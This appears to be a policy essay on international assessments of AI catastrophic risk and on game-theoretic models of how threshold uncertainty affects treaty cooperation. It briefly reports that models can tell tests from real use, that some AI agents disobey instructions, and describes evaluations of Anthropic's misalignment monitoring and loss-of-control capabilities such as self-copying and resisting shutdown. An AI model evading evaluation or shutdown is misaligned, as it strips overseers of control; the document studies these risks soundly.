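Three international efforts now synthesize research on AI risks. Governments at a 2023 summit in Britain requested the *International AI Safety Report*, whose second edition came out in February 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its members come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organizations, according to Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington. The 2026 edition of the Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) came out of a meeting that Singapore's government organized.

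| | *International AI Safety Report* | UN scientific panel | Singapore Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest report | February 2026 | July 2026 (preliminary) | July 2026 |
| Participants | Over 30 writers, with guidance from over 100 experts | 40 members with three-year terms | Over 100 contributors from 13 countries |
| Task | Summarize evidence on emerging risks without recommending policies | Assess AI's opportunities, risks and effects every year | Agree on priorities for safety research |
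| China's part | Nominated an adviser | Voted to appoint the members | Scientists, companies and a government research academy contributed |
| The United States' part | Absent from the list of nominating countries | Voted against appointing the members | Scientists and companies contributed, but the list shows no US government body |

The three groups overlap. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the first, co-chairs the second with the journalist Maria Ressa, and sits on the steering committee of the third. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing and Stuart Russell of Berkeley have roles in both the first and the third. This network is close to what Haas means by an epistemic community, and it includes people in both China and North America. The overlap also makes agreement between the three assessments weaker evidence than agreement between independent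 groups would be.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues agree that AI systems are still improving, and that models have become better at telling tests from real use, so developers could miss dangerous capabilities before release. They leave open whether progress up to 2030 will stall, continue or speed up sharply. The report's first edition, published in January 2025, reported that some experts found loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. Pouget and colleagues note that Ireland's representative dissented from an interim version in 2024, objecting that its general tone was "excessively negative".

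China's nominee gave only technical feedback, and the report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it. Beijing has therefore not endorsed its contents. Washington has not endorsed them either, although the United States attended the summit that commissioned the report. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reviewed drafts, but the list of industry reviewers includes no Chinese developer.

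UN News' *'The science is here'* summarizes three findings from the *Preliminary Report* of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI: that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, that evidence is growing that some already do not, and that reliable methods of keeping control over highly autonomous systems are lacking. The report also raises the evidence dilemma, which is that clear evidence may come too late to act on. The panel plans its next annual report for May 2027 and can publish briefs in between, as it did in September 2026.

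The General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. China, Russia and many American allies voted in favour, Newsday reported, while an American diplomat, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate". UN News cites estimates in the panel's report that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 leading AI supercomputers, and China 15 per cent. If the American government will not accept a finding from this panel, the panel has not convinced the country that matters most.

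Washington was objecting to the UN's role, since the panel had no findings yet. It went further a week before the preliminary report, when Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg said that governments should approach AI through "the lens of opportunity" rather than restriction, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026).

China supported the panel, but voting for a panel commits a country to nothing. Xinhua, the state news agency, repeated the panel's main warnings at length, including Bengio's statement that science cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. But its article, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), is in English and mostly relays a press release, so it is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders believe.

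The panel also has critics who want more control over AI companies. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train the systems. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, reports that the panel had close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic. A government that wanted to dismiss the panel could use either criticism.

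The panel's design carries a further risk. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such bodies depend on "a fragile equilibrium" between political legitimacy and scientific credibility. Pouget and colleagues had advised the UN to involve governments deeply, as the IPCC does, and to leave the fast technical work to a separate group. They feared that a purely scientist-led UN process could dilute the content on risks without gaining the legitimacy that governments' participation brings. The UN's panel is closer to that scientist-led model.

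The Singapore Consensus shows the widest agreement between American and Chinese developers. Its contributors include people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and from Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. They agreed that researchers urgently need tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested, and ways to check the AI systems that companies now use to supervise other AI. They could agree partly because, in their words, shared research priorities serve every party "at little to no competitive cost". Limits on frontier AI would require large competitive sacrifices. The contributors also list drawing clear red lines for loss of control as a research priority, so they have yet to agree where those lines are.

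### What surveys of researchers show

If experts were converging on a belief in catastrophic risk, surveys should show it. The best-known survey, from 2023, asked researchers how likely human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment was. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, reports in its *FAQ* that the median answer was 5 per cent on most versions of the question and 10 per cent on one. Respondents disagreed widely, and depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 per cent of them put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10 per cent or more. The median had also been 5 per cent in the group's 2016 survey, so it hardly changed over seven years of rapid progress in AI.

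About 2,800 of the roughly 20,000 people invited answered the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many questions were asked from the perspective of people who already believed in existential risk. He is willing to discuss the subject, as he is now a senior adviser to the *International AI Safety Report*. If other sceptics declined for the same reason, the published median is too high.

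Open-ended questions produce different answers. Researchers who told University College London what worried them mostly named misinformation, job losses and surveillance, according to Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), a second-hand account on a small website. The two results are compatible, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 per cent may still worry more about harms that are already happening. By contrast, 59 leaders and thinkers in the AI safety and existential risk communities, polled in February 2026 before a summit on the subject, gave a median estimate of 25 per cent for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. They had chosen to work on the problem, so their answers are a poor guide to what AI researchers in general think.

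None of these surveys compares American and Chinese views of catastrophic risk. The closest comparison is of timelines, in the 2016 survey. Researchers from China expected machines to outperform people at every task in a median of 28 years, and those from the United States in 76. If a gap that large persisted, the two groups could accept the same experiments and still disagree about how soon the results would matter. Progress since then has made the 76-year estimate hard to defend, and the gap may well have narrowed.

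### Evidence that stays inside companies

The most informative evidence about loss of control often concerns unreleased models or models that companies use internally, and little of it reaches the public assessments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for withholding safety information: some could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The company instead lets outside evaluators see the material and publish their conclusions.

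METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has done this several times. In May 2026 it agreed with Anthropic that the company's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but considered the company's evidence inadequate (METR 2026). A staff survey Anthropic relied on was too small, and the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion largely because of evidence that appeared after the model's release.

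The October review dealt with misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm in this way. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Their best guess was that the company was right, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders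 would suppose.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the risk is high. An assessment would find a low risk 90 per cent of the time if the risk were low, but also 60 per cent of the time if it were high. A finding of low risk should lower the government's estimate only to about 14 per cent (0.12 ÷ 0.84). Two governments whose estimates started far apart would stay far apart. The reassurance would also weaken as models improved, because it rested mainly on what they could not yet do.

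METR had much better access for its next assessment, in November, but could publish less of what it saw. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers". In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version of the report put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible.

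In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues that evaluators should publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can. She says that companies learn about each other's safety work mainly from what they publish, because sharing details privately with a competitor is legally and socially difficult. Publication also lets outside scientists judge whether the evaluators did their work well. Both points apply more strongly between governments. Chinese officials reading the November assessment would have to trust an American nonprofit's judgement of an American company, based on evidence they could not see. If Washington obtained the unredacted version, it might be convinced by evidence that Beijing could not check.

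Models that anyone can download partly get around this problem, because Chinese and American researchers can run the same experiment on the same system. Both governments could then check a danger that appeared in one of these models. But Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues estimate that such models are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, so the leading companies would already have had more capable systems for months.

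## Why it helps to know where the danger begins

Governments can agree that frontier AI could cause a catastrophe even if they don't know at what level of capability the danger starts. The economist Scott Barrett has studied this kind of uncertainty in climate change. His theory centers on the danger threshold, the level of an activity or capability beyond which catastrophe follows or becomes likely.

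Barrett (2013) argues in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that each country has a selfish reason to do its share if countries know the threshold for catastrophe and crossing it would cost far more than avoiding it, because even a small shortfall would bring on the whole catastrophe. The countries then only have to coordinate, which treaties are good at helping them do. If they don't know where the threshold is, a small shortfall only makes catastrophe a little more likely, so each country again has a reason to free-ride, even if all of them are certain that the threshold exists.

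### An example with ten states

Suppose ten states each lose 15 if their total effort falls short of the threshold, and a state loses 0.5 for each unit of effort it contributes. Effort could mean emissions cut or, for AI, capability that a state chooses not to build.

If all ten states know that 150 units are enough, an equal share is 15 units, which costs 7.5. When the other nine provide their shares, a state that withholds its own saves 7.5 but loses 15, so it contributes too. It would not contribute if the others did nothing, because providing all 150 units would cost it 75. As in the assurance game, there are two stable outcomes: either every state contributes or none does. Every state prefers the first.

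Now suppose the threshold may lie anywhere from 100 to 200, with equal probability. Each unit added within that range lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. A unit costs the state that provides it 0.5 but reduces that state's expected loss by only 0.15, so no state adds one, even though it would reduce the ten states' combined expected loss by 1.5. All ten would be better off if each provided 20 units, at a cost of 10 per state, because the total of 200 would remove the danger completely. But if nine did so, the tenth could save 10 by providing nothing, and its own expected loss would rise by only 3.

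Uncertainty about the size of the loss does much less harm. If the loss could be anything from 5 to 25 but is still 15 on average, a state that bases its decision on the average makes the same calculation as before.

The states can also tolerate some uncertainty about the threshold. A unit is worth providing as long as 15 divided by the width of the range is at least 0.5, so the range can be up to 30 units wide, for instance from 135 to 165. This means that a single state has to find it worthwhile to provide every unit in the range by itself.

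Evidence of where catastrophe begins may therefore help agreement more than further evidence that catastrophe is possible. Suppose the states assign a probability *p* to the danger being real. If they know that the threshold would be 150, contributing a share is worthwhile once 15*p* exceeds 7.5, that is, once they think the danger more likely than not. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, a unit is worth only 0.15 to the state that provides it, even when the danger is certain. If researchers narrowed the range to 140–160, restraint would be worthwhile at any *p* above two thirds.

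Evidence that the catastrophe would be worse than states had assumed does help. In the example, a loss of 50 instead of 15 would make effort worthwhile across the whole range from 100 to 200. Someone who expects loss of control to kill everybody can reasonably reply that knowing the exact threshold hardly matters. But the loss may have to be much larger to make up for uncertainty about the threshold. Barrett gives a case with twenty countries, in which costs rise with effort. If the countries know that the threshold is 600, they can coordinate when each stands to lose at least 421. If it may lie anywhere from 590 to 610, each must stand to lose at least 8,703, about twenty times as much.

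Having fewer states also helps. If two states each stood to lose 75, the total loss would still be 150, but each unit of effort between 100 and 200 would save the state that made it 0.75, more than it cost. This is encouraging for AI, since only two countries lead in it. However, both would have to believe that their own losses would be that large, and a government that ignores the harm to the rest of the world will make less effort than the world needs.

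### What groups did in the laboratory

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested the theory on 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, in 40 groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on poker chips, and another €20 to cover losses. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten €1 each. Every chip contributed earned each member of the group €0.05, but if the group contributed too few, each member lost about €15. Before contributing, the players proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding. The instructions did not mention climate change.

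*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) added 300 students and three narrower ranges. With these costs, the theory predicts that cooperation will fail once the range is wider than about 16 chips. The table combines the two studies, with ten groups in each row.

| Chips needed | Loss per player | Groups certain to be safe | Average group total | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
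|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 8 of 10 | 151 | 98% |
| 150 | €10 to €20 | 10 of 10 | 156 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €15 | 4 of 10 | 154 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €15 | 0 of 10 | 117 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €15 | 0 of 10 | 113 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 0 of 10 | 77 | 18% |
| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 0 of 10 | 80 | 25% |

In each of the two groups that failed with a known threshold, one player had given far less than they pledged. When the threshold could be anywhere from 145 to 155, the six groups that were not certain to be safe still had some chance of escaping the loss. When it could be anywhere from 140 to 160, no group had any chance, because even the most generous group gave 139 chips, one short of the lowest possible threshold. Players who faced this wider range proposed higher targets than those who knew the threshold (166 chips on average, against 152) but then gave about half as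 much.

These games involved a single decision, and cooperation held up better in longer games, where players could watch each other and adjust. Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2014), in *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds*, gave 180 students €40 each and had them play ten rounds in groups of six. If a group's total contributions fell short of a threshold, its members lost 90 per cent of whatever they had left. All ten groups that knew they needed €120 reached it. When the threshold could be any multiple of 20 from 0 to 240, each equally likely, only two groups in ten reached €120.

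In a third version, the players didn't know the odds either, because one participant had privately decided how many balls of each value went into the bag for the final draw. None of those groups reached €120. This version is the closest to AI, since nobody can state the odds that the danger begins at any given level of capability. Players' proposals in this version were a poor predictor of what they later gave, but groups that paid more in the first round went on to pay more in the rest. Dannenberg and colleagues conclude that early, costly commitments matter most when the threshold is unclear.

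Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, ran a similar game with 240 people in Australia. On average, groups had a 90 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe when they knew the threshold and a 42 per cent chance when it could be anywhere from $0 to $240. Halfway through, a surprise announcement narrowed the range for some groups. Narrowing it to $84–156 did not help (38 per cent), but a range of $108–132 seemed to (61 per cent). With ten groups in each condition, that improvement could be due to chance. Only two of the ten groups given the $108–132 range paid the $132 that would have made them safe, which was $2 more per player than an equal share of $120.

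The largest of these experiments, reported in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points* by Hurlstone, White and Newell, had mixed results. It assigned 750 people to groups of five. Uncertainty about the threshold had no detectable effect on contributions when players had to give up about half of their money to reach its expected value, but it reduced contributions when they had to give up three quarters. This is discouraging for AI, because governments expect to give up a lot by exercising restraint.

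A known threshold does not guarantee cooperation. Barrett recounts a 2008 experiment in which half of the groups missed a known target, and he thinks this was because the players could not communicate. Milinski and Innocenti, in *Climate extreme events and climate change are enforced by extortionate freeriders*, gave 540 students a known target and found that some players gave less than their share and left the others to cover the deficit. Covering it was the others' best response, but groups with too many freeriders failed. In the ten-state example, nine states would do better to contribute 8.3 each than to let the tenth state's refusal ruin them. A known threshold therefore gives states a reason to make sure the target is met, but it also lets a state use the threat of disaster to push its share onto the others.

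Experiments with students playing for a few euros can show how people respond to certain incentives, but not whether governments face those incentives. The experimenters set the payoffs, told everyone what they were and, in most of these games, made the players equal. Nobody gained an advantage from another player's loss, as a state might from its rival's. Governments can also threaten each other, pay each other and negotiate for years. The players were also more generous than the theory predicts, since purely selfish players would have given nothing when the range was 100 to 200. The effect appeared in both countries, so its direction is worth taking seriously, but the percentages can't be used to estimate the odds of a treaty.

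The history of climate and ozone policy fits the theory but doesn't confirm it. In 2009 governments agreed to keep warming below 2 °C and then pledged too little to achieve it, which Barrett and Dannenberg attribute to doubt about where the danger begins. The high cost of cutting emissions could explain the weak pledges equally well. When the parties to the ozone treaty agreed in 1990 to end CFC production, they knew how far chlorine had to fall, but they hadn't known this when they signed the original treaty in 1987.

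### Where the line might be for AI

In the game, ten countries' emissions cuts add up, so one country can make up for another's shortfall. An AI agreement is different, because if a single developer builds a system that nobody can control, restraint by others doesn't undo it.

Uncertainty about where the danger begins still does similar damage. Suppose each further step in capability is worth 0.5 to the state that takes it, and a catastrophe in which that state would lose 15 is equally likely to begin at any of the next hundred steps. The first step carries an expected loss of 0.15, which is less than the gain, so a selfish state takes it. Each safe step makes the next one riskier because fewer possibilities remain, but the state has no reason to stop until only thirty are left. A state that followed this rule would have a 70 per cent chance of causing the catastrophe before it stopped, whereas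 one that knew which step was fatal would stop just before it. If a rival is already ahead, catching up adds no danger, because the rival has shown those steps to be safe.

Most proposed treaties would draw the line at a quantity of computing power. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals made since 2023 and found suggested limits ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training, a ten-thousandfold spread:

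- 10²¹, from Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil
- 10²³, from Tolga Bilge
- 10²⁴, from Robert Trager and colleagues
- 10²⁵, from the campaign group PauseAI

Passing each of these figures would have different consequences, so they are not competing estimates of where catastrophe begins. Under Bilge's plan, for example, only a joint international laboratory could go above 10²³, and nobody could go above 2.5 × 10²⁵. Many researchers treat a limit on computing power as a first filter to pick out systems that deserve closer inspection.

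Inspectors can measure computing power, and more of it tends to produce more capable systems, but any limit on it would have to change as methods improve. Scholefield and colleagues report that Miotti and Wasil would have governments review the limit at least once a year, and that other researchers suggest a review every couple of months. Governments could still use a limit that changes this often to regulate developers, but they would have little reason to believe that slightly exceeding it would cause a catastrophe.

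A line drawn at a capability would be closer to the danger. It could be a model's ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, copy itself onto other computers, or do AI research without people. Developers already test for some of these abilities, but the results are hard to interpret. One researcher in the review, Righetti, notes that a model that fails such a test is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous, because answering questions about biology is much easier than making a weapon. Righetti suggests starting from evidence that would convince policymakers, such as a randomized trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with a model's help.

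It is hard to think of an equally convincing trial for loss of control that would be safe to run. Researchers can use a closed environment to test a model's ability to evade monitoring, but some models can now tell tests from real use. Britain's AI Security Institute has said that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. Even a threshold that a company sets for itself can be hard to apply, as METR's doubts about Anthropic's early warning threshold show.

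METR rated the risk from Anthropic's July 2026 models as low mainly because they were not yet capable enough, which suggests that the danger begins somewhere above their level. There is no agreed upper end, since some experts find loss of control implausible at any level of capability. The range therefore runs from slightly better than today's systems to never. Judging by the ten-state example, that is much too wide for an agreement, unless governments think the loss would be enormous.

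Research could narrow the range from either side. Each new generation of systems that works without disaster raises the lower end. To lower the upper end, researchers would have to show that systems of some particular kind escape control however carefully their developers work. That finding would help a treaty more than another example of a model misbehaving. But governments that thought they knew where the danger begins would have reason to build right up to that point, and a small error in measuring it could then be fatal. In the Magdeburg experiment with a known €120 threshold, seven groups out of ten contributed exactly that amount.

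### If there is no sharp line

One objection to applying Barrett's theory is that AI may have no danger threshold. The harm a system can do depends on its safeguards, the tools and accounts it can use, how many copies are running and how careful its developer is. The same model might be safe at one company and dangerous at another. The risk might then rise gradually with capability, without a sudden jump.

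If so, better measurement would not remove the incentive to free-ride. If everybody knew that each further step added one percentage point to the chance of catastrophe, a selfish state deciding how far to go would still compare 0.15 with 0.5, as it does at the outset, when the threshold could be at any of a hundred steps. In Barrett's account, uncertainty is harmful because it replaces a sudden jump in risk with a gradual increase, but here the increase would be gradual even without uncertainty.

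The objection seems stronger for misuse than for loss of control. Criminals can do a little more harm with each improvement in a model, whereas a system that can copy itself to outside computers and resist attempts to shut it down may be impossible to bring back under control. The theory also requires only a steep rise in danger, not a perfectly sharp threshold. In the ten-state example, coordination works if the danger rises from nothing to certainty within 30 units of effort.

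Governments can also set a limit without knowing where the danger begins. Barrett jokes that countries could create a known threshold by programming a doomsday machine to cause a catastrophe at a stated concentration of greenhouse gases. He seriously suggests using penalties that don't depend on where the danger begins, such as the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions. In the ten-state example with the wide range, a state that abandons its 20 units gains 7 overall, so a penalty worth more than 7 would make it keep its promise as long as the others kept theirs. The parties could then set the limit at any level they could agree on and check, including a limit on computing power. But few penalties would hurt the United States or China except those they imposed on each other, and each would have to find the penalty worth imposing.

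## How learning who gains and who loses can undo agreement

Not knowing who would gain from a treaty can make agreement easier, even though not knowing where catastrophe begins makes it harder. Writing about constitutions in 1985, the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan described a veil of uncertainty, the condition of parties who do not yet know whether a rule will favour or hurt them. They thought the veil had the effect of "making potential agreement more rather than less likely", because people who can't tell how a rule will affect them have a selfish reason to want one that is tolerable for everybody. The political scientist Oran Young applied the idea to environmental treaties in 1994. Research can remove this veil because the parties' ignorance is real, whereas people behind John Rawls's veil of ignorance only imagine that they don't know their place in society.

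The opposite view also has support. Kolstad (2005), in *Piercing the Veil of Uncertainty in Transboundary Pollution Agreements*, notes that the economist Richard Cooper studied a century of public health agreements and concluded that countries were unlikely to cooperate systematically while the benefits were uncertain. Both views can be right because they can apply to different kinds of uncertainty. A state may not know how much a treaty is worth to everyone, or it may not know how much of the benefit it will get itself.

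### Two states and one treaty

Suppose a treaty costs each of two states 4 and takes effect only if both sign. One state will gain 10 from it and the other 2, and each is equally likely to be the one that gains 10. Each expects to gain 6 on average, which is more than the cost, so both sign. If they find out who gains what before signing, the state that gets only 2 refuses, even though the treaty would bring the two states 12 in total and cost them 8. The other state could still get it to sign by paying it between 2 and 6. A smaller payment would leave the state that gets 2 worse off than it would be without a treaty, and a larger one would do the same to the state that pays.

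Now suppose the treaty protects both states from a common danger. There is a one-in-five chance that the danger is real. If it is, the treaty is worth 10 to each state, and if not, the treaty is worth nothing. Each state's expected benefit is 2, less than the 4 it would give up by signing, so neither signs. If they learn that the danger is real, both sign.

| | Net result each state expects before learning | Net result after learning |
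|---|---|---|
| One state gains 10, the other 2 | +2 for each, so both sign | +6 and −2, so the loser refuses |
| One-in-five chance that both gain 10 | −2 for each, so neither signs | +6 for each if the danger is real, so both sign |

New information can change a state's decision only by putting off one that expected to gain from signing or winning over one that expected to lose. When the danger is shared, putting states off does no harm. If the chance of danger were three in five, for example, both states would sign straight away, and learning that there was no danger would only end a treaty that neither needed. Learning the size of a shared danger therefore helps. But when the gains are uneven, learning how they are distributed can end a treaty worth having, though side payments can repair the harm.

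The states could also agree on the payment before they know who will need it. If they decide that the winner will pay the loser 4, each ends up with 2 whoever wins. Without a promise like this, an early agreement may not last. A self-enforcing treaty with yearly costs has to be worth keeping every year, and a state that found it was spending 4 to gain 2 would want to leave.

Agreement also requires that neither state knows who will gain. If one state has secretly found out, it will sign only if it is the winner. The other can infer from the first state's willingness to sign that the treaty is a bad deal for itself, and refuse.

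### What the models assume and find

Economists have studied the veil of uncertainty in models where several countries decide whether to join a treaty and then how much pollution to cut. With no learning, countries make both decisions without knowing their true gains. With full learning, they know their gains before deciding whether to join. With partial learning, they learn their gains after deciding whether to join but before choosing their cuts. Members choose the cuts that are best for the members as a group, while each outsider chooses what is best for itself. A treaty is stable if no member would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining.

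Seong-lin Na and Hyun Song Shin published an early model of this kind in 1998, with three countries that have equal costs but unequal benefits. All three join the treaty if they don't know who will benefit most, but if they learn this before joining, at most two join, and there may be no treaty. Finus and Pintassilgo (2010), in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, point out that this result assumes the countries already know the total benefit of cutting pollution, so the only thing left to learn is how it is divided.

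Kolstad considers two countries trying to agree on the cuts that would be best for the pair, and measures the difficulty by the side payment needed to make both willing. If the countries have equal costs and expect equal benefits, they need no payment. Once they know their benefits, a country would lose by cooperating if the other's benefit were more than about 1.4 times its own, because it would be making large cuts mostly for the other's sake. If each country's benefit is equally likely to take any value from zero to a maximum, as Kolstad assumes, one country would need a payment about 71 per cent of the time.

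The reasoning doesn't depend on those numbers. Before a country knows whether it will gain or lose, it can weigh its possible losses against its possible gains, but once it knows it will lose, it has no possible gain to weigh against the loss. The result depends on excluding treaties whose obligations vary with what the parties later discover. Kolstad thinks such treaties are politically unlikely, but acknowledges that allowing them would remove most of the difficulty.

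In the model in *Learning and international environmental agreements* (Kolstad and Ulph, 2008), learning how bad the damage is usually makes the world worse off, even though every country faces the same damage. Suppose 25 countries each gain 1 by polluting, and each country's pollution does either 0.12 or 0.52 of damage to every country, with equal probability. If the damage is high, two countries are enough to make a treaty worthwhile for its members, because 2 × 0.52 is more than 1, and the rest prefer to free-ride. If the damage is low, a worthwhile treaty takes nine. Countries that never learn which it is act on the average of 0.32, and four of them join.

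Each member's cut brings the world a net gain of 12 if the damage is high and 2 if it is low. If countries learn the damage before deciding whether to join, two join when it is high and nine when it is low, so the world gains 24 or 18, an average of 21. If they don't learn it first, four join and the average gain is 28. Learning raises average membership from 4 to 5.5, but the larger treaty forms when cuts do the least good. Partial learning lowers the average gain further, to 12. Full cooperation would bring 175, far more than any of these treaties.

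This result depends on free-riding by outsiders. In the same model with only two countries, neither can leave without ending the treaty. Both therefore join whenever the treaty is worth having, and learning the size of the danger does no harm. That is encouraging for an agreement between the United States and China, at least until other countries can build equally dangerous systems.

In Kolstad and Ulph (2011), *Uncertainty, Learning and Heterogeneity in International Environmental Agreements*, the damage varies independently from country to country. Ulph, Pintassilgo and Finus (2018) report in *Uncertainty, Learning and International Environmental Agreements* that the total outcome was best without learning in a clear majority of cases across the 2008 and 2011 papers.

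But ignorance about who will gain may matter only because of when states commit. In Kolstad (2003), *Uncertainty in Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, a draft about the size of treaties, countries always decide whether to join before they learn anything. Being unsure about a shared danger then has the same effect as being unsure about their own share of the benefits, because countries act on the same averages in both cases. Ignorance about who will gain therefore helps with states that would otherwise have waited to find out.

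These models also assume that a government cares only about its average result. Ulph and colleagues dropped that assumption and ran 500,000 simulations with a danger common to all countries. When governments cared only about averages, no learning was best in 87 per cent of cases and full learning in 11 per cent. When governments were extremely averse to risk, full learning was best in 92 per cent and no learning in 2 per cent. Full learning was best in 62 per cent of cases even when governments were only moderately averse to risk, meaning they would be roughly indifferent between keeping their income and taking an even gamble on doubling or halving it.

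Cautious governments form smaller treaties, or cut emissions less within them, when they don't know how bad the danger is. Ulph and colleagues suggest this may be why a climate agreement took so long. They may be right, but the cost of cutting emissions would explain the delay on its own.

### How often learning does harm

Finus and Pintassilgo (2009), in *The Role of Uncertainty and Learning for the Success of International Climate Agreements*, argue that the conditions in which learning does harm are "rather an exception than the rule", because governments are usually unsure about both the total benefit and their own share, and can use transfers. When governments are unsure about both, and countries' benefits vary independently, learning improves the expected outcome for any given set of members.

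The 2010 paper shows how much depends on what countries learn. The table compares the total expected gain when countries learn before joining with the total when they never learn.

| What countries learn | Effect without side payments | Effect with side payments |
|---|---|---|
| How much they all benefit | Better | Better |
| Who benefits most | Worse | No change with 3 countries, worse with 4 to 9, better with 10 or more |
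| Whose cuts cost most | Worse with 3 to 7 countries, better with 8 or more | Better |

Learning how much everyone benefits helps here because countries can choose how much to cut, and they cut more when they learn that the danger is greater. The same learning did harm in Kolstad and Ulph's model, where countries had to cut everything or nothing.

Learning who benefits most can do harm even when countries use side payments, because countries outside the treaty then waste effort. Suppose two of them gain 1 and 3 from each unit of cleaner air, and the cost of a country's effort is half its square. If they know their benefits, they make efforts of 1 and 3, at a total cost of 5. If each knows only that it will gain 2 on average, both make an effort of 2, and the air is just as clean at a total cost of 4. The greater the waste, the more a treaty can save its members by sharing the work efficiently.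 This is why side payments can hold together larger treaties when there are many different countries.

*Uncertainty and climate treaties* (Dellink and Finus, 2012) also reaches much more positive conclusions about learning. It uses a climate model that has realistic differences between regions and allows transfers between them.

The argument that this learning rarely harms agreement is fairly convincing for climate change, but much of it depends on models in which members pay each other exactly what it takes to keep everyone in the treaty. Kolstad describes how hard this is in practice, noting that one of the main American objections to the Kyoto Protocol on climate change was that it would pay Russia, even indirectly. The Multilateral Fund for ozone shows that payments are possible, and governments can disguise them as concessions on something else. In negotiations over the Columbia River,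 by one account that Kolstad cites, Canada got a generous share of the gains in return for more help with defence. Allies can trade favours in this way more easily than rivals can.

### Acid rain in Europe

Sulphur from burning coal and oil made rain acid over much of Europe and killed fish in Scandinavian lakes. In the 1970s Norway and Sweden, which received much of their sulphur from other countries, asked for international limits, but Britain and West Germany resisted. A convention signed in 1979 provided for research and cooperation but set no limits. In 1981 and 1982, German scientists and magazines warned that West Germany's own forests were dying. At a conference in Stockholm in June 1982 the West German government dropped its opposition, and the next year it ordered large power stations to clean their smoke. In 1985, 21 countries signed a protocol in Helsinki that required each to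 cut its sulphur emissions, or the amount crossing its borders, by 30 per cent from 1980 levels by 1993. Britain, Poland and the United States did not sign.

The political scientists Detlef Sprinz and Tapani Vaahtoranta explained positions like these in 1994 by asking how vulnerable each country was to the pollution and how much it would cost the country to cut it:

| | Cutting is cheap | Cutting is expensive |
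|---|---|---|
| The country is vulnerable | Pusher: demands strict limits | Intermediate: has reasons on both sides |
| The country is not very vulnerable | Bystander: has little at stake | Dragger: resists limits |

They applied this scheme to the ozone treaty and the Helsinki protocol, and found that it accounted for most countries' positions. It fits Britain, which had many coal-fired power stations and lay upwind of most of the damage. West Germany's reversal shows that a government's beliefs about its vulnerability matter too. German forests were about as vulnerable in 1980 as in 1982, but in between the government came to believe that pollution was killing them. In terms of the two-state example, West Germany had thought it would pay 4 to gain 2, and then decided that it might gain 10.

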